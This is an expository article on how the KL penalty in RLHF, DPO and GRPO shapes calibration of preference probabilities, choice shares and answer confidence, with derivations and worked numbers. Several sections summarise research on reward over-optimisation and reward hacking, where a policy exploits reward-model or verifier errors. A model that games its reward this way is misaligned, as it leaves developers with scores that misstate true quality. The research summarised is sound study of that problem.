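# KL regularisation in preference optimisation and its effect on calibration

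## Preference probabilities, reference models and three kinds of calibration

Developers usually finish training a large language model with a stage based on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and training makes the kind of response they preferred more likely. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both keep the model close to an earlier, fixed version of itself, RLHF with an explicit penalty and DPO with a loss function derived from the same penalty. This penalty, called the KL term, is a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Some newer methods alter the KL term, for instance by replacing it with a bonus for varied output, and others leave it out.

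A language model assigns a probability to every response it could give, and preference training changes those probabilities. Whether they remain calibrated when developers drop or change the KL term depends on the kind of probability. A preference-trained model provides an estimate of how many people prefer one response to another, the rate at which it generates one response rather than another, and its confidence that a factual answer is correct. Researchers have used "calibration" for all three, and a model can be well calibrated in one sense but poorly calibrated in another.

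### From supervised fine-tuning to policy training

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that the resulting model continues text but does not yet follow instructions well. To teach it to do so, developers use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on prompts paired with good responses.

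For preference data, the fine-tuned model produces two responses to a prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the request "Please suggest a drink", to which one response recommends coffee and the other tea. Neither is correct, and labellers will disagree. They disagree about much else too, and the paper cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two earlier projects with trained labellers.

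In RLHF the developers then fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward r(x, y). What connects rewards to preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about paired comparisons:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = e^r(y1) / (e^r(y1) + e^r(y2)) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u), which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the reward of A must exceed that of B by log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85; a 90% preference needs a difference of about 2.2. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the formula as adding independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each reward and choosing the response with the higher total.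 The formula does not specify where the noise comes from. It gives the same probability for a hundred people who would each pick A seven times in ten as for a group in which seventy people always pick A and thirty always pick B.

Developers fit the reward function r by maximum likelihood. They choose the r that maximises the average of log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) over the labelled pairs, where y⁺ is the response the labeller chose and y⁻ is the one the labeller rejected, as described in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024).

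Last comes policy training. Reinforcement learning has its own word for the model under training, the policy, written π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. That probability is a product with one factor per token, which makes the probability of a long response tiny even when the response is perfectly sensible. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

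average reward of responses drawn from π − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the supervised fine-tuned one. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate. A policy trained to maximise its scores without restraint tends to produce responses that the reward model overrates, so measured reward rises while true quality falls. This is called over-optimisation. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalises departures from the reference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the range in common use. DPO aims at the same objective but trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, using an implicit reward computed from the policy's own probabilities instead of a separate reward model (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning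 from Human Feedback*).

### What the KL term is made of

Three quantities from information theory are needed here. For a fixed prompt, the entropy of the policy is

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

with the sum running over all responses. It measures spread: a policy that always gives the same response has entropy 0, and one that divides itself evenly between two responses has entropy log 2, about 0.693 (all logarithms here are natural ones). The cross-entropy from the policy to the reference is

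H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

which is large when the policy often produces responses that the reference would rarely produce. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log-ratio between the two models:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the sum falls apart into the two quantities just defined:

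KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

Subtracting β times the KL divergence from the reward therefore penalises the policy for responses that are improbable under the reference and rewards it for spreading its probability across responses. Slocum and colleagues use this split to build a training method that weights the two parts separately. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), a paper on image generators, uses the same expansion to relate RLHF to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an older approach that adds an entropy bonus to the reward.

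Suppose a prompt allows only two responses, A and B, and a policy generates A 70% of the time. The policy's entropy is 0.611. If the reference generates each response half the time, the cross-entropy is 0.693 and the KL divergence is 0.082, which is close to zero. If the reference instead generates A 10% of the time and B 90%, the policy's entropy is still 0.611, but the cross-entropy rises to 1.643 and the KL divergence to 1.033. The KL divergence is more than twelve times as large for the same policy, and all of the increase comes from the cross-entropy. With the even reference, the cross-entropy is 0.693 whatever the policy does, so the KL term amounts to an entropy bonus plus a constant.

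The order of the two arguments in the KL divergence matters. Pretraining also minimises a KL divergence, but with the data distribution first and the model second. The entropy term is then the entropy of the data, which training cannot change, so it has no effect on the optimisation. In RLHF the policy comes first, so the entropy term is the policy's own entropy and changes during training. The KL penalty, which developers think of as a way to keep the policy close to the reference model, therefore also rewards variety in the policy's outputs. Removing the penalty removes both effects, while replacing it with an entropy bonus keeps only the reward for variety.

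### What calibration means and how to measure it

The idea of calibration comes from forecasting. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on many days is calibrated if it rains on 70% of those days. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, apply the same test to classifiers: of 100 predictions that a network makes with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, perfect calibration means that

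P(prediction is correct, given confidence p) = p

for every p between 0 and 1. Accuracy gives no guarantee of this. On a standard set of images, Guo and colleagues compared a small older network with a 110-layer one. The deep network was the more accurate of the two, and its average confidence lay well above its accuracy, while in the older network the two nearly agreed.

A forecaster can also be calibrated while knowing almost nothing. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) distinguish calibration from sharpness, the degree to which forecasts concentrate on particular outcomes. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain as their forecast every day is calibrated, but their forecasts are of little use for planning.

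A scoring rule grades a probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and a forecaster reports q. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), and lower is better. Its expected value is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is 0.21 at q = 0.7, 0.25 at q = 0.9 and 0.30 at q = 1. The logarithmic score is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Its expected value is 0.611 at q = 0.7, 0.765 at q = 0.9 and infinite at q = 1. The excess of 0.154 at q = 0.9 is the KL divergence of the forecast from the truth, an example of the general link Gneiting and Raftery note between the logarithmic score,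 entropy and KL divergence.

An improper rule can look just as reasonable. Suppose the forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If they believe an event has probability 0.7 and report q, their expected score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). This is highest at q = 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

Developers fit a reward model by maximising the average of log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), which is a logarithmic score with its sign reversed. This score is strictly proper, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best achievable fit is the one in which the modelled probability equals the true share of people who prefer each response. Real data sets are finite and often hold one label per pair, which matters a good deal. The policy training that follows is a different kind of problem, and the argument about scoring rules does not automatically carry over to it.

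Published results on calibration mostly report a different number, the expected calibration error (ECE). The recipe in Guo and colleagues is to sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the fraction correct, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its number of predictions:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |fraction correct − average confidence|

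Here is an invented model that answers 100 questions:

| Average confidence in bin | Answers | Correct | Fraction correct | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The ECE is 0.07. Since the model is overconfident in every bin, that is also the difference between its average confidence (0.81) and its overall accuracy (0.74).

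One weakness of ECE is that the score can change with the number of bins, as *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns, which limits how far its values can be trusted. In an extreme hypothetical case, a model gives 50 answers at confidence 0.7, of which 45 are correct, and 50 answers at 0.9, of which 35 are correct. With a bin for each group, the ECE is 0.20. With one wide bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so the ECE is zero. Newer estimators avoid bins, for instance by smoothing over neighbouring confidences, as *V-ECE* (2026) describes, but the binned version is still the one commonly used.

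The other weakness is that ECE ignores whether the probabilities carry any information. A model that reports confidence 0.74 on each of the same 100 questions and gets 74 right has an ECE of zero. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) makes this its central criticism and concludes that calibration measures should not be used to judge how good a system's probabilities are. It recommends the average of a proper scoring rule instead.

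The Brier score shows what they are after. In a bin where the forecast is p and the event occurs with frequency q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) carries this through to a sum over all bins and arrives at

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average of (p − q)², the squared counterpart of ECE. Resolution measures how far the bins' frequencies spread around the overall frequency, and uncertainty depends only on that overall frequency. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) attributes the partition to Murphy (1973). For the model in the table, reliability is 0.0065, resolution 0.0364 and uncertainty 0.1924, giving a Brier score of 0.1625. The model that always predicts 0.74 has no reliability penalty and no resolution, so its Brier score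 is 0.1924. This constant model does better than the model in the table on ECE but worse on the Brier score, and the Brier score's ranking seems right.

Ferrer and Ramos are persuasive about choosing between systems, but a calibration measure is the natural tool for the narrower question of whether a stated probability can be taken at face value. It is sensible to distrust any ECE reported without an accuracy or a Brier score.

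### Fitted preferences, choice shares and answer confidence

Calibration always compares a probability with a frequency, and in preference training there are several candidates for each.

| Quantity | How to compute it | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted preference probability | σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), from the reward model or from DPO's implicit reward | The share of people who prefer y1 to y2 |
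| Choice share | π(y1) / (π(y1) + π(y2)), from the policy | The same share of people, if one wants the policy to mirror them |
| Answer confidence | The probability the policy gives to its answer to a factual question | How often such answers are correct |

The fitted preference probability is a forecast of which response labellers will prefer. One can check it by grouping held-out labelled pairs by the model's estimate and counting how often labellers agreed with the model in each group.

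A choice share describes behaviour, and whether it should match anything is open to argument. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the best way to reduce income inequality, where a survey finds people split 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% over four policies. A model that picks the most popular policy 99% of the time misrepresents the public, and Slocum and colleagues would prefer it to reflect the range of views. Xiao and colleagues call a policy preference-matching when its shares equal those the reward model implies, and they ask for this property only where no single answer is correct. Even on matters of taste, preference matching can be argued against. If labellers disagree partly through inattention, a policy that copies their shares also copies their mistakes, and Slocum and colleagues concede that some overweighting of the majority then reduces this noise,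 much as a vote does.

Answer confidence can be checked against an external standard, whether the answer is right. Wang, Jiang and colleagues define ECE for a policy in this sense, by sampling answers from the policy and comparing the probabilities it gave them with how often they are right.

The fitted preference probability can be exactly right while the choice share is badly off. Xiao and colleagues describe a prompt on which 51% of labellers prefer y1 and 49% prefer y2. The reward model has learned this split perfectly and gives y1 a reward only 0.04 higher. With no KL term, the policy that maximises average reward produces y1 every time, so the choice share is 100% while the fitted probability is 51%. Average reward, like the improper scoring rule above, is linear in the probabilities, so it is highest when all the probability is on the response with the larger reward.

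Restoring the KL term prevents that collapse but also lets the reference model influence the policy. Xiao and colleagues show that this influence can distort the choice share even when the reward model represents human preferences without error. In the extreme case, if the reference never produces y1, the policy never does either, whatever people prefer. The researchers also generated pairs of responses to each prompt with two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and computed the reference's choice share within each pair. Very many shares were close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's probabilities for the same pairs were spread much more evenly. They suspect response length is the cause, since each extra token multiplies a response's probability by another factor below one. However, these shares compare two exact strings, and thousands of different strings recommend tea. How often a model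 recommends tea depends on the total probability of all of them, which may be far less extreme than the share within any one pair.

Answer confidence can be miscalibrated even when the other two kinds of calibration hold. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer the wrong answer to a factual question because it repeats a popular misconception. A reward model that assigns that preference a probability of 70% is calibrated to the labellers, and so is a policy that gives the wrong answer 70% of the time. But 0.7 is much too high as the probability that the answer is correct. Slocum and colleagues do expect a connection in practice, because they think training that concentrates probability on preferred responses will make a model sound confident whether or not it is right. This prediction does not follow from the definitions, and only experiments can settle it.

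We can compare the methods on preferences using a prompt with two possible answers, A and B, where 70% of people prefer A. One reference model generates A 50% of the time, and another generates it 10% of the time. A perfectly fitted reward model scores A 0.85 higher than B, which gives a fitted preference probability of 70%. This is the same for both references because fitting the reward model doesn't involve the reference. A's choice share starts at 50% with the first reference and 10% with the second. Its value after training depends on β and on whether and how the training objective uses a reference.

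## What the KL term does in RLHF

The RLHF objective is average reward minus the KL term. The policy that maximises it has an exact formula, which gives how often the policy chooses A in the two-answer example for any β and any reference policy.

### The optimal policy

For a fixed prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Taking −β outside the sum, and writing r(y)/β as the logarithm of e^(r(y)/β), puts everything into a single logarithm:

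J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)) )

The inner denominator resembles a probability distribution, except that its values over all responses do not add up to 1. Call their total Z. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Now replace the denominator by Z · π*(y). The policy's probabilities sum to 1, so log Z comes out of the sum as a constant:

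J(π) = −β · KL(π‖π*) + β log Z

Z depends on the reference, the rewards and β, but not on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the only policy that maximises the objective. Training amounts to moving the policy as close to π* as the network and the algorithm allow.

The two-answer prompt provides a check. With the even reference, β = 1, and rewards of 0.847 for A and 0 for B, Z is 1.667 and log Z is 0.511. A policy that gives A 70% of the time has an average reward of 0.593 and a KL penalty of 0.082. Subtracting the penalty from the reward leaves 0.511, the maximum. A policy that always gives A has a reward of 0.847 and a penalty of 0.693, which leaves 0.154.

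Z cancels when we compare two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, e^(r(A) − r(B)) is the odds that people prefer A, so

odds of A under π* = (odds of A under π_ref) × (odds that people prefer A)^(1/β)

| β | A's choice share, reference at 50% | A's choice share, reference at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.4% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 20.6% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 37.7% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.8% |

The fitted preference probability is 70% in every row. The choice share equals it only when the reference is even and β = 1. At β = 0.1, the top of the usual range, the policy almost always gives A. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy gives every response a nonzero probability whenever the reference does, and presents this as a guarantee against collapse. The guarantee is weak because even B's 0.02% probability satisfies it.

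### How training applies the penalty

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is infeasible to compute exactly, because the sum runs over every possible sequence of tokens. Developers estimate it from responses sampled from the policy (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025, *A Comedy of Estimators*). The log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so training can apply the penalty token by token. Usually, each token receives a penalty of β(log π − log π_ref), and the reward model's score is added at the end of the response (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The training algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then maximises the net reward.

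Suppose a three-token response scores 2.0. The policy gave its tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reference gave them 0.25, 0.9 and 0.8. The log-ratios are 0.693, −0.405 and 0, which sum to 0.288. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.029 and the net reward is 1.971. The middle token slightly increased the net reward, because the policy gave it a lower probability than the reference did. A single response can therefore have a negative penalty, though the average penalty over the policy's responses cannot be negative.

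Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, adds a KL estimate directly to the loss, whereas PPO deducts the penalty from the reward. PPO's deductions accumulate over a response and so may discourage long answers, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). GRPO's estimate for each token is ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π_ref/π. This has the same average as the log-ratio, but it varies less and is never negative.

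But training follows the gradient of the estimate, which can be wrong even when the estimate is correct on average. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that, on responses from the current policy, GRPO's penalty has the gradient of a KL divergence with its arguments swapped, so that the reference comes first. That divergence does not include the policy's entropy, so the split into cross-entropy and entropy no longer describes the penalty's effect. The swapped penalty also changes the optimum. With the even reference and β = 0.1, A's share would be about 94% instead of 99.98%.

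Shah and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems, placing each of two KL estimators in either the reward or the loss. Only subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Configurations with this unbiased gradient produced models that did better on mathematics and on college science questions outside the training material. Putting the plain log-ratio in the loss gives a gradient that averages zero, so it adds noise without restraining the model, and several of those runs became unstable. Training with GRPO's estimator was stable when it was in the loss but collapsed when it was in the reward. A finding that the KL term is useless or harmful may therefore come from a faulty implementation.

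### What the penalty protects

A reward model is most accurate on the kind of text that labellers compared, which usually came from the reference model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for the KL term in RLHF, which keeps the policy close enough to the reference model for the reward model's scores to be reliable.

Fluency also depends on the penalty. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores a garbled response 3 points above a sensible one, and the reference model assigns the garbled one a probability e^40 times lower. Under π*, the odds of the garbled response against the sensible one are e^(3/β − 40). At β = 0.1 the odds are e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. Halving β to 0.05 raises them to e^20, and the policy produces almost nothing but the garbled text. The reference model's probabilities enter the objective only through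 the KL term, so without it the reward model alone has to distinguish plausible text from implausible text.

Maximising average reward alone pushes the policy towards a single response, even with a perfect reward model, and the KL penalty also counteracts this collapse. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, attribute the collapse to the objective itself, since better exploration would not prevent it. They cite earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward made outputs less fluent and more repetitive. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the objective, and adds that a KL term only opposes the pressure and needs careful tuning to prevent collapse. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability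 of the outcome, which removes the advantage of outcomes that are already common.

### The reference as prior, the reward as evidence

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of the evidence. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference as the prior and e^(r(y)/β) as the likelihood.

Korbak and colleagues assume that rewards are never positive, so e^r(y) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. Suppose r(y) is the log-probability that response y is inoffensive. With β = 1, π*(y) is π_ref(y) times the probability that y is inoffensive, divided by the overall probability that a response from the reference is inoffensive. This is a posterior, the distribution of the reference's responses given that they are inoffensive. RLHF then becomes variational inference, a standard technique for finding the distribution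 closest to a posterior among those a model can represent. Korbak and colleagues value this view because it separates the question of whether π* describes the behaviour developers want from the question of whether training gets near it.

For other values of β, this is still ordinary Bayesian updating, but the evidence is raised to the power 1/β. Its strength is therefore set by hand, and a small β makes it very strong. At β = 0.1, a 70:30 preference counts as if ten independent sources had each given odds of 7 to 3. Yet the policy learns from only one reward model, which makes the same errors every time.

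A posterior is calibrated if the prior is calibrated and the likelihood is right. Korbak and colleagues mention that larger language models tend to have well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, as one reason to keep the whole distribution and not only its best response. Their argument supports starting from the reference, but it does not make the result calibrated, because the preference data measure what people approve of and the update gives them decisive weight. For example, a reference that is calibrated on a certain kind of question might be 60% confident in a correct answer and 40% confident in a popular misconception. If 70% of labellers prefer the misconception, π* gives the correct answer a probability of 39% at β = 1 and about 0.03% at β = 0.1.

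Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary. It offers little help in choosing β, and it does not explain why reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in earlier experiments.

### Over-optimisation with and without the penalty

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured, under controlled conditions, how much protection the KL term gives when the reward model is wrong in places. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human labellers. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, the one the gold model scored higher was always marked as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and fitted proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to the rest. They then optimised policies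 from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for fitted constants, the curves were

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − b d)

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The researchers chose the formula for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the decline. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

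Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all their reinforcement learning runs. They varied it in one experiment, where the policy and the proxy reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. At a given KL divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but produced no measurable gain in the gold score, which depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would have done.

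The formula for π* predicts the rise in the proxy score. π* has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same KL divergence, so a penalised run should gain more proxy reward per unit of divergence. The derivation does not include true quality. In this experiment, the penalty limited over-optimisation by keeping the policy closer to the reference model, but it did not produce a better policy at the same divergence. To choose β well, a developer needs to know roughly where true quality peaks, and with that knowledge they could also stop training at that point.

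This result comes from one setup in 2022, and Gao and colleagues warned that it might be particularly sensitive to their training settings. PPO also discourages large steps away from the most recent policy, and they did not know why this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats their rise-and-fall curve as the closest forerunner of its own work, but notes that it includes no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

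A more recent experiment suggests that the choice of reference matters as well as the distance from it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies reference resets, in which training periodically pauses to replace the reference with the current policy. If each round reaches its optimum, it multiplies the policy by another e^(r/β), up to normalisation. After k rounds the result is proportional to π_ref · e^(kr/β), the same target as keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/k. In tests on summarisation, lowering β on that schedule clearly beat a fixed β, but resets did better still. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable, while a smaller β does not ensure this. The results probably differ because real runs stop well short of the shared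 optimum.

### When the reward model's errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the measured reward as true utility plus an error, and shows that what a KL penalty can guarantee in principle depends on how often the error is extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct), as it does for stock market returns. The paper proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

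If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward with little KL divergence by moving a tiny amount of probability onto responses with very high scores. Suppose a policy gives responses scoring above 1,000 a total probability of one in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the reference. This raises average reward by at least about 1. If the reference exceeds a score of t with probability 1/t³, a heavy tail, the KL divergence is only 0.013. With a threshold of a million and a probability of one in a million, the reward still rises by at least about 1, and the divergence is less than 0.0001. If the reference exceeds t with probability e^(−t), a light tail, the divergence is 0.99 at a threshold of 1,000 and stays near 1 at higher thresholds. In the heavy-tailed case, nearly all the extra reward is error, and true utility does not change.

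Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, lowering β towards zero instead raises true utility without limit, provided utility has no upper bound. They tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B, by scoring tens of thousands of random and generated texts and by searching for token sequences with extreme scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of its outputs would gain about 0.02 in reward at a KL divergence of 13.35.

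This seems to conflict with the fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect the explanation is that errors and utility are not independent. In one of their examples, a reward model makes errors only on middling responses. Optimising hard for high scores then selects middling responses whose errors raise their scores, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. They also stress that their theorem shows that bad policies exist near the reference, not that training will find them, and that a bounded reward rules the problem out.

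*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) identifies a similar limitation by a different argument. A KL penalty bounds how much the policy changes but not in which direction, so it keeps reward hacking rare only if the reference policy rarely hacks and the divergence stays small. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that no event's probability can change by more than √(KL/2). At a divergence of 0.02 that allows a change of 10 percentage points, and at 2 or above the bound rules out no change. Divergences in Gao and colleagues' experiments went well past 2.

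### Dropping the term on checkable tasks

Since 2025, several groups have removed the KL term when training models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 (or −1) for a wrong one. Liu and colleagues argue that such a reward stays accurate however far the policy moves, which removes one main reason for the penalty, and that dropping it saves the memory and computation used by the reference model. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the term because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Magistral* (2025), on Mistral's reasoning models, adds that under GRPO the policy diverged substantially even with the penalty, so the reference model was not worth the computation. *UloRL* (2025) follows *DAPO* in omitting the term.

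The formula for π* shows that the penalty would reduce accuracy only slightly on problems the reference sometimes solves, but greatly on those it almost never solves, which are the ones these recipes are meant to solve. With a reward of 1 or 0, the odds of a correct answer under π* are the reference's odds times e^(1/β), a factor of about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At that setting, π* almost always solves a problem that the reference solves one time in ten, but it solves a problem that the reference solves one time in a million only 2% of the time. The penalty also keeps correct responses in the proportions the reference gave them. Without it, every distribution over correct responses has the same expected reward, so the one the policy learns depends on chance details of training.

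Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters using plain PPO with a 1-or-0 reward, no KL term and no entropy bonus, and report stable training throughout. A survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), cites comparison runs from that paper as evidence that a KL term held back the growth of response length. It also describes a Skywork-OR1 test in which the term pulled the policy back to the reference until the divergence was close to zero and scores on a mathematics competition stopped improving. However, two other projects in the survey, including *Logic-RL* (2025), which uses GRPO's version of the term, kept it and still improved substantially. *DAPO* dropped the term and raised its competition score from 30 to 50 through a series of changes. Its step-by-step comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping the term, so the result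 is evidence that training can succeed without the penalty, but not that removing it helped.

These results weaken Korbak and colleagues' argument that reinforcement learning degenerates without a KL term, and that RLHF owes its success to that term rather than to reward maximisation. On checkable tasks, reward maximisation alone has worked well, though it has not always kept outputs varied. The *DAPO* team saw entropy fall quickly in early runs with ordinary PPO and GRPO, until some groups of responses were nearly identical. Both algorithms cap how much an update can raise a token's probability, normally at a factor of 1.2, so a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The team raised the cap to 1.28 so that rare tokens could gain more probability in each update.

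*Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that a KL penalty maintained entropy better and more stably than such measures, and that it reduced overfitting to spurious rewards. Shah and colleagues found that it can steady asynchronous training, in which the policy learns from responses produced by older versions of itself. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by making only one policy update per batch of responses. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term got worse over training when rewards were sparse. However, the KL term in that paper measured distance from the recent policy that had generated the data, so the result is evidence for limiting the size of each step, not for staying near an original model. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* emphasises that checkers also make mistakes, which undercuts the premise that a checked reward is accurate everywhere.

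In their survey of post-training, Wang and colleagues report that long runs that keep the KL term stall after a few hundred steps, because the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference comes to dominate the objective. *Scaling Up RL* resets the reference to avoid this. In the Bayesian reading, each reset turns the posterior into the next prior and then applies the same kind of evidence again. The penalty still stabilises training, but each reset weakens the influence of the original model, and of whatever calibration it had, on the policy.

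## How DPO uses the reference model, and what its preference probabilities depend on

The exact formula for π*, the optimal policy in RLHF, can be inverted to give the reward for which a given policy would be optimal, relative to a given reference model. DPO uses this to train the policy so that its implied reward predicts the preference labels.

### Deriving the loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

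r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The last term looks like an obstacle, because Z is a sum over every possible response. But Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so β log Z cancels in the reward difference that the Bradley-Terry model uses:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ( β log(π*(y1)/π_ref(y1)) − β log(π*(y2)/π_ref(y2)) )

DPO puts the policy under training, π, in the place of π* and fits it to the labelled pairs by maximum likelihood, just as developers fit a reward model. The loss for one pair is

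−log σ( β log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) )

The implicit reward of a response is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Training uses the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to responses already in the data, so it doesn't require sampling responses from the policy.

Leaving out β log Z does not restrict the preferences DPO can fit, because it only shifts every reward for a prompt by the same constant. Rafailov and colleagues show that, among rewards that differ only by such a constant, DPO selects the one with Z = 1. On the two-answer prompt with an even reference and β = 1, the rewards were 0.847 for A and 0 for B, and log Z was 0.511. Subtracting 0.511 from both gives 0.336 and −0.511. These are log(0.7/0.5) and log(0.3/0.5), the implicit rewards of a policy that generates A 70% of the time.

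### The reference as a fixed offset

Rearranging the terms inside σ separates the two models:

β · [ log(π(y1)/π(y2)) − log(π_ref(y1)/π_ref(y2)) ]

The first logarithm is the policy's log-odds of y1 against y2, which changes during training. The second is the reference model's log-odds, which is constant for each pair, and the DPO code that Lambert reproduces subtracts it as a constant. Developers can therefore compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, store them, and train without the reference model in memory. According to Lambert, this halves peak memory use.

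This is logistic regression with an offset. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome by passing a fitted score through σ, and an offset is a known number added to the score with no coefficient to estimate. Training normally starts with the policy as a copy of the reference, so the bracket is zero, every fitted preference probability starts at 0.5, and the loss on every pair starts at log 2, or about 0.693. Even if the reference generates A only 10% of the time, the initial prediction is that 50% of people prefer A.

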